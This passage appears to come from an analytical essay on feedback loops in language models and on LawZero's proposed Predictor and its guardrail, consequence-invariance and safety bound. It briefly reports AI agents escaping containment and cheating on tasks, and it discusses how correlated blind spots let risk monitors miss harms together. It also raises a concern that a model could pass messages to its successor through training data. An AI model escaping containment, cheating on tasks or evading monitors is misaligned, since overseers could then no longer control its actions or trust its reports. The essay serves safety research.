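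*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's past replies matter in ordinary conversations by replacing them with one-sentence summaries or keeping only the latest exchange. The next reply was often just as good with about an eighth of the text. One reason is that 36.4% of users' messages made sense on their own. Huang and colleagues also saw mistakes and habits of style spread from one reply to the next, which they call context pollution. Because a summary still feeds back some of what the model wrote, using summaries only partly removes the influence of earlier replies.

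*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a more precise method, which edits one assistant turn at a time and replays the user's recorded messages. Earlier replies still affected later ones after a control for length, and some turns had a larger effect than others. A drawback of replaying fixed messages is that a real user might have responded differently to the edited reply.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Consistency | Multi-step work |
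|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | One inserted word in the assistant's turn | The second answer shifts, towards or away from agreement | Not tested |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Own answer kept, hidden, or attributed to another model | Fewer changes of answer, but only when labelled as the model's own | Not tested |
| Nam and colleagues | Inserted answers in the assistant's turns or the user's | Models adopt positions from either turn | More inserted mistakes do more harm |
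| Cheng and colleagues | Failed solutions, from the same model or others, in the user's turn or absent | New attempts resemble failed ones | Lower accuracy; one model gets worse as it revises its own work |
| Sinha and colleagues | Share of inserted mistakes in the assistant's turns; older turns kept or dropped | Not tested separately | Mistakes raise the error rate, except in models that reason first |
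| Huang and colleagues | Own replies kept, summarised or mostly dropped | Mistakes and style carry over | Quality of replies often unchanged |
| *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* | One of the assistant's replies edited | Not tested separately | Particular replies affect later performance |

None of these studies makes all four comparisons with the same answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey came closest. Their entropy experiments compared a model's own text with text from other models and moved both kinds between turns, but they measured the model's confidence about the next token, not whether its later answers were consistent or correct.

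Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems when its own wrong first attempt is hidden, and 60% when that attempt stays in the model's turn. If it solves 62% when another model's equally wrong attempt is put there instead, only 2 of the 20 percentage points lost depend on who wrote the attempt. If it solves 70% when its own attempt is moved to the user's turn, 10 of the 20 points come from labeling the attempt as the model's own.

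To measure how much earlier answers affect later ones, researchers would have to run every version of a conversation on the same problems. A model makes more mistakes on problems that are hard for it, so conversations that contain mistakes will go worse even if the mistakes don't affect later answers. Most of these studies avoided this by inserting errors at random, but then the model didn't write the inserted words. Kumaran and colleagues avoided both problems by letting the model answer first and then either keeping or hiding that answer.

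## Whether separate probability queries avoid the feedback loop

Putting each question in a fresh input keeps a model's earlier answers from affecting its later ones. The central component of LawZero's proposed Scientist AI would answer queries this way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. Most of that argument concerns how developers would train the component, and separating the queries is only a small part of it.

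### A system trained to estimate what is true

Bengio and colleagues call the component the Predictor. Its output Q(y | x) is the probability that statement y is true, given context x. Training moves Q towards a Bayesian posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is a fixed dataset of n records, and P₀ is a prior, which should be broad and might favour shorter explanations. P_n is what an ideal reasoner who started from that prior would believe after taking in all the data. A real Predictor can only approximate it. Here, "honest" means that the Predictor reports its estimate without regard to the effects of the report. An honest estimate can still be wrong.

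The dataset separates "X is true" from "someone said X". It records direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proven statements as facts. It records nearly everything else as a communication act, with its source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s² is false, but the record that the society made the claim is true. Fornasiere and colleagues consider a case where such claims flood the internet. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat them, while the Predictor should mainly learn more about the people who make them.

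Since most human writing would count as communication acts, the Predictor could end up learning to predict only what people say. To prevent this, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever the data contain "A wrote X", and the Predictor must give it a probability. Suppose a compound is equally likely to be toxic or not, and a laboratory reports toxicity 90% of the time if it is toxic and 20% if it isn't. One report of toxicity raises the probability that it is toxic to 0.82, and a second, independent report raises it to 0.95. If the second report was copied from the first, the probability should stay at 0.82. A system that only imitated text would not necessarily distinguish between these cases.

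### What the authors blame for unwanted goals

Bengio and colleagues want to avoid "implicit agency", which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They trace it mainly to imitation and to rewards based on consequences. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate people, who have goals and usually want to stay alive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* gives the same account. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio applies it to 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped containment and cheated on tasks.

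Neither cause is the loop in which a model conditions on its own text. Bengio and colleagues prohibit a loop that runs through training, where the effects of a system's outputs determine how developers adjust it. Under their requirement, which they call consequence-invariance, training may penalise the Predictor for giving a wrong probability about the future, but may never reward or penalise it for what happens when someone releases its answer. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the network based on their results in deployment.

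Statelessness, meaning that no record of earlier queries affects the answer, has a smaller role. The paper describes it as a "further mitigation" against strategies that need such a record.

Statelessness couldn't do much more than that, because the network inside an ordinary chatbot is arguably stateless too, and only the surrounding software stores the conversation. A model trained on human approval might still favour answers that its raters liked, even if it were asked only isolated, stateless yes-or-no questions.

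### Five risk checks

A surrounding program would also use the Predictor to check its answers for risk. Before releasing an answer, the program queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without release. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also gives a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without release were 0.1%, release would raise the log-odds by about 6.1, and the program would return no prediction.

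Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that need many such checks to fail, or a few to fail very badly. For example, suppose a harmful project needs five separate answers, and the check on each one misses the danger 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five checks fail with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose each check's input includes the earlier verdicts, and a miss raises the next check's chance of missing to 60%. The probability that all five miss is then 0.1 × 0.6⁴, or 1.3%, which is about 1,300 times as high as it is without the earlier verdicts. An error can't spread in this way if the verdicts are left out of the input.

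But separate checks aren't necessarily independent. Suppose the Predictor cannot detect one unusual poison, which appears in 2% of projects, so every check on those projects misses it. If each check misses 8.2% of the time on the other projects, its overall miss rate is still 10%. All five checks then miss together on 2.0% of projects, which is worse than with the loop.

| Arrangement | Chance that the first check misses | Chance that all five miss |
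|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 10% | 0.001% |
| Each check sees the earlier verdicts | 10% | 1.3% |
| Separate checks with a shared blind spot | 10% | 2.0% |

A fixed network makes this problem hard to avoid. If it returns the same score whenever it gets the same query, repeating the query repeats any mistake. A fixed rule can also coordinate answers across separate queries without any memory, for example by rating every request that involves a certain supplier as safe.

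The paper uses an example with independent errors to give a sense of scale. A chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which requires the guardrail to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the probability that a Predictor makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper describes the 1% as only illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. An earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), makes a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs find winning strategies anyway, because training rewards them for winning. The safety argument therefore depends on training giving the Predictor no comparable reward for causing harm.

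### The safety bound

Training involves chance, since the network starts with random parameters and usually sees the data in a random order. The same procedure could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its use, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing nothing at all. Their theorem is

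P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors are defined by grouping all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss, which measures the distance from P_n. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any band. If at most one in a billion Predictors in any band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

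The theorem follows because, after training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad times its original share, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is a weighted average over the bands, so it has the same upper bound. The theorem also assumes that training never produces a Predictor that random initialisation couldn't have produced.

The entire difficulty is showing that the two factors are small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Low-loss bands are especially hard to study because a network with random parameters almost never predicts well, so researchers couldn't learn what share of accurate Predictors is dangerous by drawing random networks and checking them. The paper suggests borrowing sampling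 methods from statistical physics.

The paper argues from geometry that R_shell is small. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each possible query, and asks how much of the error falls on the queries that matter for a particular harm. Suppose those queries make up 1% of the dimensions, and a Predictor becomes dangerous if they contain at least 2% of its squared error. If every direction of error is equally likely, the paper's formula puts the chance of this below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹ with a million dimensions, but at about 0.14 with a thousand.

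So a great deal depends on how many errors are independent. A network that misjudges one question about a poison will probably misjudge its paraphrases and translations too, so the effective number of dimensions could be much smaller than the number of queries. The authors acknowledge that their exponent can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which Predictors vary a lot with little increase in loss. An error shared across many related queries could be such a direction.

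The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in consequence-invariant training favours harm, so training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident. Critics of an earlier version of the proposal objected that selecting for accuracy might itself produce a system with goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a system would have to underestimate harm on many related queries. Training would penalise each of those errors, because the safety queries are part of the training objective. I find this persuasive for harms that the training queries cover well, but much less so for an unusual poison that hardly appears in them.

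The theorem also measures danger by P_n, not by actual outcomes. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the ideal posterior will not reflect it either, and a Predictor that matches the posterior may still count as safe. The authors assume separately that the posterior, used with the guardrail, stays within the chosen limit. Their argument does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or interactions between several Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and offers no absolute guarantee.

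### Answers copied into later queries

A guardrail sometimes has to take earlier queries into account, because a user could split a dangerous request into five parts that each look harmless and would each pass a separate check. The proposed design therefore allows the context of a risk check to include a history of past queries. The Predictor still keeps no record of its own, but the surrounding program can give it one, and if that record contains the Predictor's earlier answers, the feedback loop returns.

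Ordinary language models handle extra statements in their input badly. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by adding a statement to factual questions. A false statement cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell when the added statement was the answer the model had given without any context. An ideal reasoner would have ignored that answer, since it gave the model no new information.

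Bengio and colleagues answer this, at least in principle, by requiring the Predictor to treat its released answers as interventions in Ortega and colleagues' sense. Learning that the program released a low risk score may change the Predictor's estimates of later events, since a user may act on the score, but it must not change its estimates of anything already settled, such as whether the substance in the first request was poisonous. If training achieved this, a miss would no longer raise the next check's miss rate from 10% to 60%. A program could also show the Predictor the earlier requests without its verdicts, which would still reveal a split request.

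### The Explainer's sampled statements

For questions that need more computation than a single run of the network provides, the design adds an Explainer, a generative model that proposes relevant unobserved statements. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, which the system uses to sample the statement as true or false. The system then scores the original question with the sampled statements in the context, and averages the results over several samples.

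This is a feedback loop with statements in place of tokens. Suppose the question is whether a pump will fail this month, and the Explainer proposes "The valve is cracked". The Predictor assigns that statement a probability of 0.3, and assigns pump failure a probability of 0.8 if the valve is cracked and 0.1 if it is sound. The right answer is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Sampling once whether the valve is cracked instead gives 0.1 in 70% of cases and 0.8 in the rest, so one draw can settle the conclusion, as the name "Mia" did in the actress question. Averaging over several samples reduces the problem, but with ten samples the average still falls below 0.2 about 15% of the time.

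Fornasiere and colleagues' main safeguard is that the Predictor scores every statement, so a statement gains no credibility from the Explainer having proposed it. They say the generating part may even produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator judges them.

A biased Explainer couldn't mislead a perfectly coherent Predictor by choosing what to mention, because averaging over a statement's two truth values gives the same answer whichever statement the Explainer picks. But a real Predictor will be only approximately coherent, so an Explainer could push the answer up or down by picking the statements where the discrepancy is largest. Potash found small discrepancies in recent language models after written reasoning, but did not search for the worst cases.

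Bengio and colleagues expect the sampled statements to make hidden goals easier to find, because the system has to reason through sentences that people can read. They acknowledge that the network could contain knowledge that never appears in those sentences. This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a system to report what it internally represents, not just what people would say. They claim to solve this problem only partially.

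### Programs that act on the scores

A program can turn separate scores into an agent. Suppose it queries the Predictor for the probability that a software test will pass after each of three changes, and gets 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. It makes the third change, runs the test, adds the result to the context and queries the Predictor about the next three changes. The whole system now acts to make the test pass. If someone edits one line so that the program picks the change with the lowest score, the system will act to make the test fail, even though the Predictor is the same.

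The program could rebuild an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would keep the information needed to predict text, since it can be queried about which token comes next in a given document. If the program sampled a token from each answer and added it to the next query, it would generate text autoregressively, and personas could then form as they do in a chatbot.

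The authors accept that a system built on the Predictor can be an agent even though the Predictor isn't one. They want the system's goals written in ordinary code that people can inspect. LawZero calls this explicit agency and describes it as a visible outer loop that keeps the system acting until the task is done. In my example, anyone can read the line of code that selects the highest score.

However, knowing the goal doesn't reveal the plan. "Choose the action with the highest predicted profit" is short and easy to audit, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the chosen action will be a price cut or a fraud. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. Critics also point out that an honest predictor would be a valuable component for someone building a dangerous agent, and that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building such an agent.

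The guardrail is meant to prevent dangerous plans, and it depends on a good description of the harm to avoid. The authors concede that a description able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own, and they leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor to later work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article from November 2026, the first planned use is to monitor other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. The Predictor can block some of a monitored agent's actions, but the agent still conditions on its own output at every step.

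### Predictions that change the world

A prediction can also affect the thing it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who forecasts that Brazil will lose and can make the forecast accurate by playing badly. A public forecast from a trusted AI system could have a similar effect, even if the system did nothing beyond issuing it.

The authors handle this by asking what would happen if the program released a particular number. A released prediction q should satisfy

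q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

so that it is still right once people have reacted to it. This equation can have several solutions. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of collapse if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance otherwise, because a high forecast makes customers withdraw their money. Both 0.05 and 0.90 are then accurate forecasts, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. The equation can also have no solution. If a forecast above 50% persuades enough drivers to stay at home that the chance of a traffic jam falls to 20%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 80%, every possible forecast is wrong.

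Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of number to the surrounding program, which must follow explicit and audited criteria. It might release 0.05 for the bank because that leads to less harm. If no number would be accurate, it can release one with the smallest error. I think the program is the right place for this decision, but it still involves choosing which outcome to bring about, and the query alone couldn't make that choice.

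Their formal definition of consequence-invariance is meant to stop the Predictor from making such choices itself. If relabelling the future leaves the past unchanged and the prior treats the relabelled future as equally likely, training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes correct once it is released, so a Predictor could steer the number without ever being wrong. If the Predictor itself is invariant, it must match any push to the right at +3 with an equal push to the left at −3, so it can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point.

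The Predictor could still steer the number towards zero from both sides, because that behaviour is unchanged by mirroring. The paper points out this gap. It requires only the training process to be invariant, since a partly trained Predictor will have lopsided errors, and it says the property is hard to certify from behaviour alone.

Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that a system which ignores its own influence will make worse predictions. The newer design largely answers this objection because the Predictor has to estimate the effects of its released answers. It is less clear whether the Predictor can do so accurately, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating such counterfactual questions accurately as an open problem. Critics add that a learner often can't work out what an action would cause from records of what happened unless it makes causal assumptions or runs its own experiments.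 Bengio and colleagues do make such assumptions, including that causes precede effects and that the same mechanisms operate in the past and the future. They also suggest creating small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

A slower feedback loop runs through the training data. People act on a Predictor's answers, the results enter the next dataset, and developers train a new Predictor on it. One critic worried that a system could in effect send itself messages this way. The authors allow later observations into a future dataset but forbid them from affecting the current training run, so no Predictor is rewarded for shaping its successor's data. A Predictor's answers can still affect that data, though. If a forecast causes a bank run, the next Predictor will learn from the record of the bank's failure.

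### Whether a single score is free of persona

Even without the feedback loop, each probability an ordinary language model gives is an average over all the authors who might be answering, and the wording of the query affects how much each author counts.

Suppose a prompt leads a model to assign a 70% probability to a careful writer and 30% to a careless one. When asked to name the capital of Australia, the careful writer says "Canberra" 95% of the time and the careless one 30%, so the model generates "Canberra" with probability 0.76. When asked "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", the careful writer says "Yes" 95% of the time and the careless one, who agrees with most questions, says it 80% of the time. The model's probability of "Yes" is then 0.91. For "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", the careful writer says "Yes" 5% of the time and the careless one 80%, which gives 0.28. If a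 more casual prompt reversed the probabilities of the two writers, the probability of "Yes" for Sydney would rise to 0.58, although the network's knowledge of Australia hadn't changed.

Generating and scoring can therefore disagree even when no output is fed back to the model. In Huang, Sun and colleagues' guessing game, for example, some models rejected almost every number but would have named one if asked directly. Separate queries don't remove a model's preferences either. A single query would have revealed Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for "heads".

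A score can also reflect how true a claim sounds. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models labelled examples that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned to recognise plausible claims would label the examples correctly but fail the test. During pre-training, models switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility, so more training didn't steadily make them better at telling the two apart.

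The Predictor's separate syntax for facts is meant to address this problem. A query about what people would say should return a mixture of what different authors would say, while a query in factual syntax should return an estimate of the truth. This works only if the factual syntax keeps its intended meaning on subjects where the training data contain few verified facts. Otherwise, the Predictor might learn to estimate which statements its developers' sorting process would mark as facts, and even a careful process can differ from the truth.

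Bengio and colleagues expect the intended meaning to prevail over distorted ones because it explains more of the data. If a compound really is toxic, that one fact can explain laboratory results, warnings and reports in many languages, while a distorted meaning would fit some of them poorly. They present this as an assumption to test. They suggest checking whether scores stay the same across paraphrases and translations, and whether factual queries differ from queries about what people say. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he named the possibility that these meanings drift.

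These tests need a trained Predictor, and LawZero hasn't reported results from one. Its research page listed no such results in late November 2026, and the experimental paper listed there studies ordinary language models. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The authors don't intend to start the Predictor from an existing language model, but they say that fine-tuning one on their kind of data could provide early evidence.

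The coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues would make a good early test. A fair coin is equally likely to land heads or tails whatever depends on the result, so a consequence-invariant Predictor should give heads a probability of 0.5 whichever task heads would lead to. Researchers could run this test with single queries and no sampling.
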